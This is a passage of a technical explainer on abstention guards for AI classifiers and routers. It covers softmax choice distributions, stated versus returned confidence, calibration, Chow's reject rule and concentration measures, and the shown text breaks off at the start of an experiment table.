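# Using the spread of a model's answer probabilities to decide when it should abstain

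## What the guard reads and what it decides

Many uses of AI require a model to pick one option from a list, such as which department should receive a customer's message, which tool a software agent should call next, or whether a post is allowed or forbidden. The model can often also give a probability for every option. These probabilities sum to one and form the model's choice distribution. A guard is a rule outside the model that compares a score, usually taken from this distribution, with a threshold and then releases or withholds the pick. Researchers call withholding an answer abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention broadly as refusal to answer and counts hedged replies as partial abstention. A system that chooses from a list can abstain in two ways. The guard can withhold the model's pick, or the model can pick a none option,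 an extra entry such as "none of the above" that the caller adds for this purpose.

Suppose a model must route a support ticket to billing, shipping, technical support or sales, or answer "none of these". It picks billing and, when asked, writes that it is 90% sure. Its choice distribution gives billing 0.34, shipping 0.26, technical support 0.18, sales 0.10 and "none of these" 0.12. A guard that relies on the written 90% sends the ticket to billing, but one that requires the top option to have a probability of at least 0.50 holds it back.

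### Logits and softmax

The probabilities start as raw scores called logits, one for each option, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum over all options:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The ticket's distribution comes from logits of 2.00 for billing, 1.73 for shipping, 1.36 for technical support, 0.78 for sales and 0.96 for "none of these". Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all five multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

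Dividing by the sum forces the probabilities to add up to one over whatever list the caller supplies. Billing's 0.34 is therefore a share of this list. If the caller removes "none of these" and the other logits don't change, billing rises to 0.39, although the ticket is the same. If only billing and sales remain, billing gets 0.77. In practice the logits also change somewhat, because the model processes the shortened list from scratch. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, measured this effect on lists with several right options. After removing the highest-ranked right option, Munot found that the average probability of the next one differed by 0.01 to 0.13 from the value that simple rescaling predicts, depending on the model and the dataset.

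The overall scale of the logits also matters. Dividing them all by a positive number, the temperature, sharpens the distribution if the number is below one and flattens it if it is above one. Billing would have a probability of 0.48 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.27 at a temperature of 2. The order of the options doesn't change, but a guard with a threshold of 0.45 would release the ticket at 0.5 and withhold it at 2.

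### Four ways to obtain the distribution

Getting a choice distribution from an ordinary language model takes the least compute if you label the options A to E, ask for the letter alone, and look up each letter's probability as the next token (a word or piece of a word). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, do this with one prefill, a single pass over the prompt that generates no text. They keep only the option letters' probabilities and rescale them to sum to one.

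The rescaling can hide a fault. The ticket's five numbers would look the same whether the letters held 99% or 1% of the model's probability before rescaling. Zhang and colleagues call this total the "answer mass". With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, a mistake in the prompt template reduced the answer mass to 0.000, but the answers still looked plausible. It makes sense to check the answer mass before any guard relies on the distribution.

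Letters also introduce bias, because models tend to favour some letters and some positions in the list whatever the input is. On two tasks with 20 options, Zhang and colleagues found that reversing the list changed the answer on about 33% of items, averaged over eleven models. Averaging over all rotations of the list, so that each option occupies each position once, lowered this to 14% on one task and 18% on the other. This takes one prefill per option, or five for the ticket.

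A caller can instead score the option names. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) take the log probability of each option's name as a continuation of the prompt, divide it by the number of tokens in the name, and apply softmax to the results. Without the division, names with more tokens would be at a disadvantage. For example, a two-token name whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of 0.25, so it would rank below a one-token name at 0.4. Azizi and colleagues also tried scoring only the first token at which the names differ, and the two methods' accuracy agreed within the margin of error throughout. Scoring full names requires evaluating one continuation per option, and the interface has to return probabilities for text the caller wrote as well as text the model generated.

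Both the letter method and the name method need log probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned them on request. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google provides them only for the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI does not provide them for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided them. Google may be restricting access further. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer, J_Kvt, reports getting log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get log probabilities directly.

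A dedicated decision head outputs the distribution itself, so the caller has access to it. Typed decision models write no text and return a probability for each option the caller supplies. The open versions that Azizi and colleagues examined use such a head. The software inserts a marker token into the input for each option, the model computes one number at each marker in a single pass, and a softmax with a fixed temperature turns these numbers into the distribution. The best-known commercial model of this type is Jev, which the startup TypeSafe AI launched in September 2026. The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions* gives its price as 4.2 US cents per million input tokens with free output, and its response time as under half a second. Jev may work differently from the open models, since TypeSafe has not disclosed the details of its architecture.

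Where an interface returns only text, the caller can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. This works with any model, but each repetition costs money. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé drew four samples per item in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, at 4.0 times the cost of a bare label. Using the probability of the label token added nothing to the cost, and asking for a written confidence raised it to 1.7 times. Four samples also give a coarse estimate, since the share of any option can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. Even 100 samples would not reliably show which option is more probable for the ticket, because billing leads shipping by 0.08 and the standard error of that difference would be about the same size.

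### Stated confidence and returned confidence

The 90% in the ticket example is stated confidence, a level that the model writes in words or numbers when asked. It is generated text like any other, and models favour certain numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences to sort by sentiment. The model used eight different values across the whole dataset and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Wen and colleagues note in their survey that earlier studies had found models overconfident when they state such figures.

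A full table of probabilities can also be stated confidence. The prompt in *General Decision Models* (2026) instructs ordinary language models to write a confidence and a number between 0 and 1 for every option. The result has the same format as a decision head's output, but the model wrote the numbers as text, so they may not match the probabilities with which it would pick each option.

Returned confidence is a number that a decision service computes from the choice distribution and sends back with the answer. For Jev, *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula, in which K is the number of options:

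c = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The formula gives 0 for an even split and 1 when all the probability is on one option. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) checked it on 1,567 answers whose unadjusted top probability could be recovered, and the formula reproduced the returned value to within 0.01 every time. For the ticket, the formula gives (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.18. So the ticket has a stated confidence of 0.90, a top probability of 0.34 and a returned confidence of about 0.18.

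When the number of options is fixed, returned confidence ranks cases exactly as the top probability does. The rankings can differ when lists vary in length, because a returned confidence of 0.50 corresponds to a top probability of 0.60 with five options and 0.75 with two. This matters to anyone who wants to use one threshold for both lengths.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good a score is. Calibration is agreement between the score and the observed frequency of being right. By Munot's definition, a model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns probability p, a share p is correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers into bins by score and averaging the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size. Discrimination is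 how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half.

A model that writes 90% on every ticket and routes 90% of them correctly is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and a guard can't use the score to tell right answers from wrong ones because it is the same on every ticket. A score of 0.35 on every right answer and 0.34 on every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a guard could use it to separate the two perfectly. Calibration and ranking can also diverge on real data. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that, averaged over four classification datasets, random numbers had a lower calibration error than the token probabilities of Qwen3-32B, 0.223 against 0.283. The random numbers ranked answers no better than chance, with an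 AUROC of 0.482, while the token probabilities reached 0.623.

Miscalibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature to labelled examples and cut the average calibration error on a 20-option banking task from 0.223 to 0.088. Rescaling by a single temperature doesn't change which option ranks first. Poor discrimination can make a guard counterproductive. When Azizi and colleagues gave open typed decision models options whose names contradicted their written definitions, the models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Raising the confidence threshold then rejects right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

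### Coverage and selective risk

A guard's performance is measured by its coverage, the share of cases in which it lets an answer through, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Suppose ten tickets have top probabilities of 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47, 0.41 and 0.34, and the model is wrong on those at 0.81, 0.47 and 0.34. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher top probability in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76.

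| Threshold | Answers released | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.40 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.50 halves the error rate and withholds three tickets, one of which the model had right. Raising it to 0.70 withholds two more right answers and no wrong ones, so both the error rate and coverage get worse. Stopping the confident error at 0.81 takes a threshold so high that it also withholds four right answers. How much coverage is worth giving up depends on how bad it is to misroute a ticket compared with having a person read it.

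Stated confidence takes few distinct values, which is a practical problem because the guard can only set thresholds between them. On the film-review task, it took eight values. Merdjanovska and colleagues could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the answers, but the next available threshold rejected 39.7%. They then replaced each written digit with an average over possible digits, weighted by the model's token probabilities. This produced 630 distinct values, and they could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. The method needs log probabilities, so it cannot be used when the interface returns only text.

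### Three reasons for a weak selection

In the ticket example, the selection is flat because the top option is only slightly more probable than the second. The guard can detect this from the probabilities, but it cannot use them to determine which of at least three possible causes is responsible.

The model may lack the information it needs to answer. Perhaps the ticket mentions an error code that only the technical staff would recognise, so one department is right but the model cannot identify it. Abstaining is sensible here because a stronger model, a longer prompt or a human reader could find the right department.

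Several options may be right. A ticket from a customer whose parcel never arrived and who wants the charge reversed could go to either billing or shipping. Because the probabilities must sum to one, two good options split the total. Munot points out that five identical copies of a right answer could each receive 0.20 without any doubt about the content. Withholding such a ticket gains nothing if either department can handle it. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess*, a vendor's account of setting thresholds for routing financial complaints, recommends scoring either category as a match when both are acceptable, which also changes the error count. Under that rule, the ticket's 0.34 and 0.26 add up to 0.60 on acceptable answers, so a guard that checks only the top option's probability understates the case for release.

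The message may also fit none of the departments, as when it is a job application. The "none of these" option covers this case, but its probability of 0.12 is hard to interpret by itself. All the options share the same total, so that number depends on how well the four departments seem to fit. Without a none option, softmax would still divide the full probability among the departments, and one of them would have the highest.

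Wen and colleagues make a related distinction between causes in the query, such as ambiguity or missing information, and causes in the model's knowledge. Under their formal rule, the system abstains if either an answerability score or a confidence score falls below its own threshold, so it can abstain on a question with no good answer even when confidence is high. For a list of departments, one way to estimate answerability is to ask a separate yes/no question about each one. Those probabilities need not sum to one, so billing and shipping could both be high, or all four departments could be low. Munot ran such questions on three decision models and found the answers poorly calibrated in the middle of the range, with a calibration error of 8 to 18 percentage points once the many near-zero answers were excluded.

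## Theory: measures of concentration and what each can detect

To apply a threshold, a guard has to reduce the choice distribution to a single score, usually the highest probability. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, list several other scores used to decide which of a classifier's predictions to accept, including the gap between the top two probabilities, the entropy and the Gini index. These scores all rank cases identically when there are two options, because the higher probability determines the lower one, but they can rank cases differently when there are three or more.

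### Formulas and ranges

In the table below, K is the number of options including "none of these", p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest probabilities, and logarithms are natural. Each example lists the probabilities of four departments, followed by that of "none of these". The flat ticket, from the previous section, is (0.34, 0.26, 0.18, 0.10, 0.12). The near tie is (0.48, 0.47, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01). The last column uses (0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.85), where "none of these" has the highest probability.

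| Measure | Formula | Range | Flat ticket | Near tie | None wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | p₁ | 1/K to 1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Rescaled top probability | (p₁ − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) | 0 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Top-two margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 0 to log K | 1.51 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Normalised entropy | entropy / log K | 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
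| Sum of squares | Σ pᵢ² | 1/K to 1 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Effective number of options | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 1 to K | 4.17 | 2.21 | 1.37 |
| Margin over none | best real option − none | −1 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.80 |

Entropy, normalised entropy and the effective number rise as the distribution spreads out, while the other measures rise as it concentrates on one option.

Unlikely options account for a much larger share of the entropy than of the sum of squares. In the near tie, the last three options hold 5% of the probability but contribute 22% of the entropy and less than 1% of the sum of squares. The sum of squares is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same option. Economists call it the Herfindahl index of market concentration, and one minus the sum is the Gini impurity. The inverse of the sum is easier to interpret, because it equals m when there are m equally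 likely options. By this measure, the flat ticket is about as spread out as four equally likely options, and the near tie is about as spread out as two.

The near tie is a stronger selection than the flat ticket by most of the measures, but the weakest of the three by the top-two margin. Both results are accurate, because three of the near tie's five options have almost no probability and the other two are almost equally probable.

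Every measure of spread ranks the last distribution as by far the most concentrated, but its most probable option is "none of these". A guard that checked only the spread would release it. If the software then sent the ticket to the highest-ranked department, billing would get a message with a 5% chance of belonging there. The guard therefore has to check which option is most probable as well as how far it leads. The sign of the margin over none shows whether a department is more probable than "none of these".

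Rescaled top probability, which Jev returns as its confidence, and normalised entropy both adjust for the number of options, K, so an even split over all the options scores the same whatever K is. The adjustment can mislead when most of a long list is irrelevant. Suppose two options have a probability of 0.50 each and any others have 0. On a list of two, the rescaled top probability is 0 and the normalised entropy is 1. On a list of 20, they are 0.47 and 0.23, which looks like a moderately clear choice even though the model is still evenly split between two options.

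### Dropping the none option

Some software removes the answer "none" from the results, which reduces K from five to four, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The next table gives the measures before and after this step.

| Measure | Flat ticket | Near tie | None wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.85 → 0.33 |
| Rescaled top probability | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.81 → 0.11 |
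| Top-two margin | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.07 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.39 → 0.98 |
| Effective number of options | 4.17 → 3.43 | 2.21 → 2.17 | 1.37 → 3.81 |

The first two distributions barely change, because "none" had little probability in them. The last goes from the most concentrated to the flattest, (0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.20). A guard that required a high top probability would now withhold that answer, so dropping "none" might look harmless.

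That is luck. Suppose the model had returned (0.12, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.85), with "none" just as probable as before but billing well ahead of the other departments. Dropping "none" multiplies every remaining number by 1/0.15, which raises billing from 0.12 to 0.80. A guard with a threshold of 0.75 would release that answer. But 0.80 is the probability of billing assuming that some department is right, and the probability of that assumption is only 0.15. Any test involving "none" therefore has to use the original probabilities.

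### Chow's rule

How high the top probability should be depends on what mistakes cost. C. K. Chow worked out the optimum in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and the derivation is short. Let a wrong answer cost E, an abstention cost A, and a right answer cost nothing. Assume for now that the probabilities are true posteriors, meaning that among all cases with the same input, option i is right in a share pᵢ of them. Releasing option i then costs E(1 − pᵢ) on average, which is lowest for the most probable option. Abstaining costs A. The guard should release the top option when

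E(1 − p₁) < A, or equivalently p₁ > 1 − A/E

If a misrouted ticket wastes ten minutes and having a person read it takes six, the threshold is 0.40. Releasing the flat ticket would waste 6.6 minutes on average, so the guard withholds it. Releasing the near tie would waste 5.2 minutes, so it goes to billing, even though shipping is almost as likely. If reading takes only two minutes, the threshold rises to 0.80 and the guard withholds both. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same cost ratio of 0.2 to show that once the probability is known to exceed 0.80, it makes no difference whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96. With five options, p₁ is never below 0.20, so the guard releases everything if reading a ticket takes more than 80% of the time an error wastes. The threshold applies to the top probability itself, so a guard that uses the rescaled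 version has to convert the threshold for each list length.

None complicates the costs. Take a ticket with 0.42 on billing, 0.46 on none and 0.12 on the other departments together, with errors at ten minutes and readings at six. Sending it to billing costs 5.8 minutes on average, slightly less than a reading, so the simple rule releases it although none is ahead. But if no department is right, somebody has to read the message sooner or later anyway. Abstention then wastes time only when a department was right, and its average cost is A(1 − p_none), or 3.2 minutes. The rule becomes to release the best real option when

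E(1 − p_best) < A(1 − p_none)

and the guard now withholds the ticket. A test of the margin over none is a rough substitute for this rule when nobody has worked out the costs.

### Why top probability is the best score for true posteriors

Many organisations can't say how much loss to assign to an abstention, but can say what error rate they will accept or how many cases their staff can read. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy has the same form whether the goal is to minimise total loss from errors and abstentions, maximise coverage under a cap on selective risk, or minimise selective risk at a required coverage. The strategy is to pick the option with the lowest expected loss and release it if that loss is below some threshold. If every error counts the same, the expected loss is 1 − p₁, so the guard only needs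 the top probability.

For a fixed coverage, a guard minimizes expected errors by releasing the cases with the highest top probabilities. Suppose it instead releases a case with a top probability of 0.70 and withholds one at 0.80. Swapping them leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors among the released answers by 0.10. The same kind of swap would improve any guard that doesn't release cases in order of top probability.

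When a guard caps selective risk, the highest risk it accepts for a single case is usually higher than the cap. Suppose eight cases each have a 5% chance of error and two have a 30% chance. Releasing all ten gives an average error rate of 10%, so a guard with a 10% cap can release cases with three times that risk. When many cases share the score at the threshold, Franc and colleagues' optimal guard releases a random fraction of them. This matters when the score is the model's stated confidence, because half the answers may have the same score of 95%.

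Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, reached the same conclusion from hypothesis testing. They treated "this answer is right" and "this answer is wrong" as competing hypotheses. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for a given rate of rejecting right answers, the rule that lets through the fewest wrong answers is to abstain when the likelihood ratio of right to wrong falls below a threshold. When the top probability equals the chance of being right, this ratio increases with p₁/(1 − p₁), so both rank answers in the same order. This holds even if the probabilities of the other options are wrong, as long as the top probability is accurate.

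The assumption also sets a checkable limit on the share of cases a guard withholds. Each withheld case has an error chance of more than 1 − t, where t is the threshold, and together these cases can't contain more errors than the model makes without a guard. The share withheld is therefore at most the unguarded error rate divided by 1 − t. Hellman and Raviv (1970) derived this bound for two classes in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, and the same argument works for more. If a model is wrong on 10% of tickets, a guard with a threshold of 0.80 should withhold no more than half of all tickets. If it withholds 70% of a large sample, the model's top probabilities are too low.

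### What the other measures are optimal for

Entropy and the sum of squares are the right scores for different losses. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, describe three measures as expected losses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong pick and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is 1 − p₁. Under the log loss, which is −log of the probability assigned to the right option, the expected loss is the entropy. Under the Brier loss, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, it is 1 − Σpᵢ². They proved that it is best to accept cases in order from lowest to highest expected loss, calculated with the same loss used to evaluate the results. A test with a random forest that predicts forest cover from map data supported this, and the choice of measure mattered most when results were evaluated by counting errors.

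A router acts on one option, so that option's error rate is what counts. Even when every probability is correct, ranking by entropy can put a riskier case ahead of a safer one. For example, the top option in (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) is wrong 40% of the time, while the top option in (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) is wrong 45% of the time. Yet the first distribution has nearly twice the entropy (1.23 against 0.69) and a lower sum of squares (0.40 against 0.51), so either measure would make the guard accept the riskier option first. Both measures depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options, which doesn't affect how likely the top option is to be right.

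Low entropy does limit the error rate. Hellman and Raviv proved that, for any number of options, the chance of error is at most half the entropy in bits (the natural-log value divided by 0.693). For the near tie, this bound is 0.65 and the actual chance of error is 0.52. For the flat ticket, the bound is above 1, so it gives no information. Relying on the bound also requires a strict threshold. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the guard would have to withhold every answer with entropy above 0.1 bits, a level that a contest between two options reaches when their probabilities are about 0.987 and 0.013.

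### When the probabilities are wrong

In practice, a guard doesn't have the true posteriors, so it uses the model's estimates in Chow's formula. *Soft Dice Confidence* (Borges, Pacheco and Silva, 2024) calls this the plug-in rule. The proof of optimality assumes true posteriors, so it doesn't cover the plug-in rule, and another measure may rank the cases better.

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives an example of two images with class probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The first class is the most probable in both. The first image is safer to accept by top probability (0.60 against 0.55), entropy and the sum of squares, but the second is safer by the top-two margin (0.32 against 0.21). If a guard can release only one of the two answers, which one it releases depends on the measure it uses.

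If the numbers are true posteriors, top probability gives the better order, because the first answer is right 60% of the time and the second 55%. But the model may tend to give too much probability to unlikely classes. If the third class is never right, rescaling the top two probabilities to sum to 1 gives the top class 0.60/0.99, or 0.61, for the first image and 0.55/0.78, or 0.71, for the second. The second answer is then clearly safer, which matches the order given by the margin. Cattelan and Silva offer this explanation for why margins can beat top probability. A score that depends only on the top two probabilities is unaffected by how the rest is spread.

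With three or more options, rescaling the logits can also change which picks look safest, even when every case gets the same temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises the first image's top probability to 0.70 and the second's to 0.75, so the second image now has both the higher top probability and the larger margin.

The log ratio of the top two probabilities, log(p₁/p₂), avoids this problem. It equals the difference between the top two logits, so using the same temperature for all inputs multiplies their scores by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. For Kuboyama's pair, the scores are 0.43 and 0.87. Heng and Soh proved that this score is also optimal if the top probability is accurate and the options below second place have very little combined probability. It generally did better than top probability in their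 tests on images and text whose style differed from the training data.

Neither kind of margin helps if the errors in the probabilities differ from option to option. For example, when the model gives an option 0.80, billing might be right 65% of the time and sales 90%, so one threshold can't suit both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing image classification, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. But each threshold needs its own labelled examples, which may be scarce for a department that receives few tickets.

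### Comparisons on image classifiers

Most of the evidence on which measure works best comes from image classifiers, and much of it predates guards on typed decision models. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept each model's predictions fixed and changed only the score used to order them. They judged each score by the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, scaled so that a perfect ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1. The table gives their results for two models. They chose EfficientNet-V2-XL because its top probability was unusually bad at separating right answers from wrong ones, and VGG16 as an older, less accurate model whose top probability already worked well.

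| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL, original | EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuned temperature | VGG16, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.440 | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Top-two margin | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.190 |
| Log ratio of top two | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Sum of squares | 0.449 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.194 | 0.197 |

On the EfficientNet, the measures performed very differently before temperature tuning and almost equally well after it. The log ratio reached the same level without tuning. This fits the explanation that the model puts too much probability on unlikely classes, and so does the poor result for entropy, which gives those classes the most weight. On VGG16, top probability performed best of the five measures, and tuning brought no meaningful gain.

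The practical difference can be large. With its original top probability, the EfficientNet's error rate never fell below 5% at any coverage, and it rose at low coverage. After Cattelan and Silva adjusted the score, the same model reached a 2% error rate while answering 55.3% of cases. The best adjustments brought considerable gains on 58 of the 84 models, but nothing they tried improved noticeably on plain top probability for the other 26. They suspect the problem comes from training methods that use softened labels, such as label smoothing, which teaches a model to leave some probability on every wrong class.

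Kuboyama compared top probability, entropy and the top-two margin on smaller classifiers, using two standard test sets of 10,000 images each. In the first four combinations of model and test set, each measure was best at least once. To be certain which measure was best, someone would have to label 68% to 91% of the images, across ten combinations. Finding a measure within a small tolerance of the best still required labelling 50% to 67%. A team with a few hundred labelled tickets may not be able to tell which measure suits its own model.

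In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 abstention methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. The methods included top probability and networks trained specifically to abstain. No method was clearly best, and most differences were not statistically significant.

Given these results, top probability is a sensible default, and the log ratio of the top two probabilities is the first alternative to try. It is hard to say how far the image results carry over to short lists. Stray probability can spread over far more options with a thousand classes than with five departments, so ignoring the lower options probably helps less for the ticket.

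### Why dispersion cannot show that every option is wrong

All of these measures use only the choice distribution, and softmax has already discarded the overall level of the logits, which the guard needs. Suppose a model must assign each message to one of four departments, with no "none" option. A billing complaint produces logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0. A job application produces −4, −8, −9 and −10, because no department fits it. Each logit is ten lower than the complaint's, so softmax gives both messages the same distribution, (0.973, 0.018, 0.007, 0.002). Every measure in this section therefore gives them the same score, and no threshold can release the complaint and withhold the application, however much labelled data the caller has for setting it.

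The general reason is that the probabilities are conditional on the list. Without a none option, 0.973 is the chance that billing is right if one of the four departments is right. The chance that billing is right without that condition is

P(billing is right) = P(the list contains the right answer) × 0.973

If half of the messages like this one belong to no department, the result is 0.49. The guard can't estimate the first factor from the four probabilities, because they sum to one regardless of its value. An input that fits no option sometimes produces a flat distribution, which a dispersion measure will detect. But an option can take nearly all the probability just by fitting less badly than the others. For example, a message from a job applicant who mentions a salary may look far more like billing than like shipping.

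Using the raw logits doesn't reliably solve this problem. They keep the common level that softmax removes, but the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so nothing forces a high level to mean a good fit. In Cattelan and Silva's tests, the highest raw logit ranked right answers above wrong ones much less well than the top probability did. The scores, where lower is better, were 0.768 against 0.440 on the EfficientNet and 0.338 against 0.184 on VGG16. Those tests covered ordinary errors on familiar classes, so they don't show how well raw logits would detect a missing answer.

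Another approach is to compare several models. Hofman and colleagues write that a single distribution "pretends full certainty" about itself. Suppose one model gives billing 0.90 and shipping 0.10, and another gives the reverse. Their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, the same as if both models had given 0.50 and 0.50. Subtracting the average of the models' individual entropies leaves 0.37 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. This difference, the mutual information, measures the models' disagreement separately from the doubt they share.

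Hofman and colleagues tested mutual information on image models that were trained on ten classes of small photographs and then given pictures of house numbers. Computed across a group of separately trained models, it separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.776 for a measure based only on disagreement about the winning class. They warn that such results depend on the kind of unfamiliar input. The method also multiplies the computation needed, and it fails when all the models predict the same wrong department.

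Adding a "none" option takes less work, and it gives the missing-answer case a place in the distribution. If "none" gets 0.60 of the probability for the job application, the departments share the remaining 0.40, so billing can't exceed 0.40. This helps only if the model gives "none" a high probability when no other option fits, which has to be tested because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

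### The guard in pseudocode

The guard below takes the probabilities as the model returned them, including the one for "none". The threshold t can come from Chow's rule, and m is the smallest acceptable margin over "none". With t at 0.40 and m at 0.10, the guard withholds the flat ticket, releases the near tie to billing, and withholds the last example because "none" had the highest probability. A caller can also withhold near ties by adding a test on the margin between the top two answers.

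If t is above 0.50, any real option that passes must already be more probable than "none". Checking for "none" is still useful because it records why the guard withheld the answer. If "none" wins often, the list may lack an option, whereas if real options often win but fail to pass t, the model may need more information about each case.

```
guard(p, none, t, m):
    best = the real option with the highest probability

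    if p[none] >= p[best]:
        withhold, reason: "none won"
    else if p[best] < t:
        withhold, reason: "weak selection"
    else if p[best] - p[none] < m:
        withhold, reason: "too close to none"
    else:
        release best
```

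## Experiments comparing what models say with the probabilities they assign

A guard can get a model's stated confidence through any interface that returns text, but stated confidence doesn't always track the choice distribution. In the ticket example, the model stated 90% confidence while its top choice had a probability of 0.34. Experiments on real models find similar gaps, and in most of them stated confidence is worse than the choice distribution at predicting which answers are right.

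### High stated confidence with a weak selection

How often a model overstates its certainty depends on how the prompt asks it to respond. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in scenarios that called for certainty and others that called for uncertainty. When the scenario called for uncertainty, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. The model also put most of its probability for that number on 5, so averaging the possible digits, weighted by probability, would have changed little, although it gave finer thresholds on the film reviews.

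Stated confidence can stay high because nothing forces a model's figures for rival answers to sum to one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model with no information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan. It might put 60% on the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% on 1990. They suggest that merely mentioning a claim makes it look more credible to a model that has little to go on. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time, and added up the ten confidences. The totals often exceeded 1, and they tended to be higher on questions the model had answered wrongly. (The confidence here was the probability of "yes" when the prompt asked whether an answer was right, so it sits between stated confidence and a choice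 distribution.)

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense) found that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer they gave than in the same answer from a user. A router that asks "how sure are you?" right after the model answers therefore gets an inflated figure. Some small models can't reliably state a confidence figure at all. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the best of three prompts got a readable number from SmolVLM on only one of five trial items.

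### A four-phase study of answering and abstaining

The fullest comparison on multiple-choice questions comes from Google DeepMind. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into questions with four options: the right answer, a similar wrong one, a dissimilar wrong one and an unrelated one. They used 1,000 questions for calibration and another 1,000 for the experiments, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. None of the models wrote out reasoning before answering.

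In the first phase, the models had to pick one of four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers read the probabilities of the four option numbers and fitted a temperature on the calibration questions. The fitted temperature was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, so the original probabilities were far too concentrated. In a separate pass, each model saw the question and its own answer and chose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The table compares the two measures of confidence on the test questions.

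| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, original probability | Calibration error, after temperature | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probability after temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
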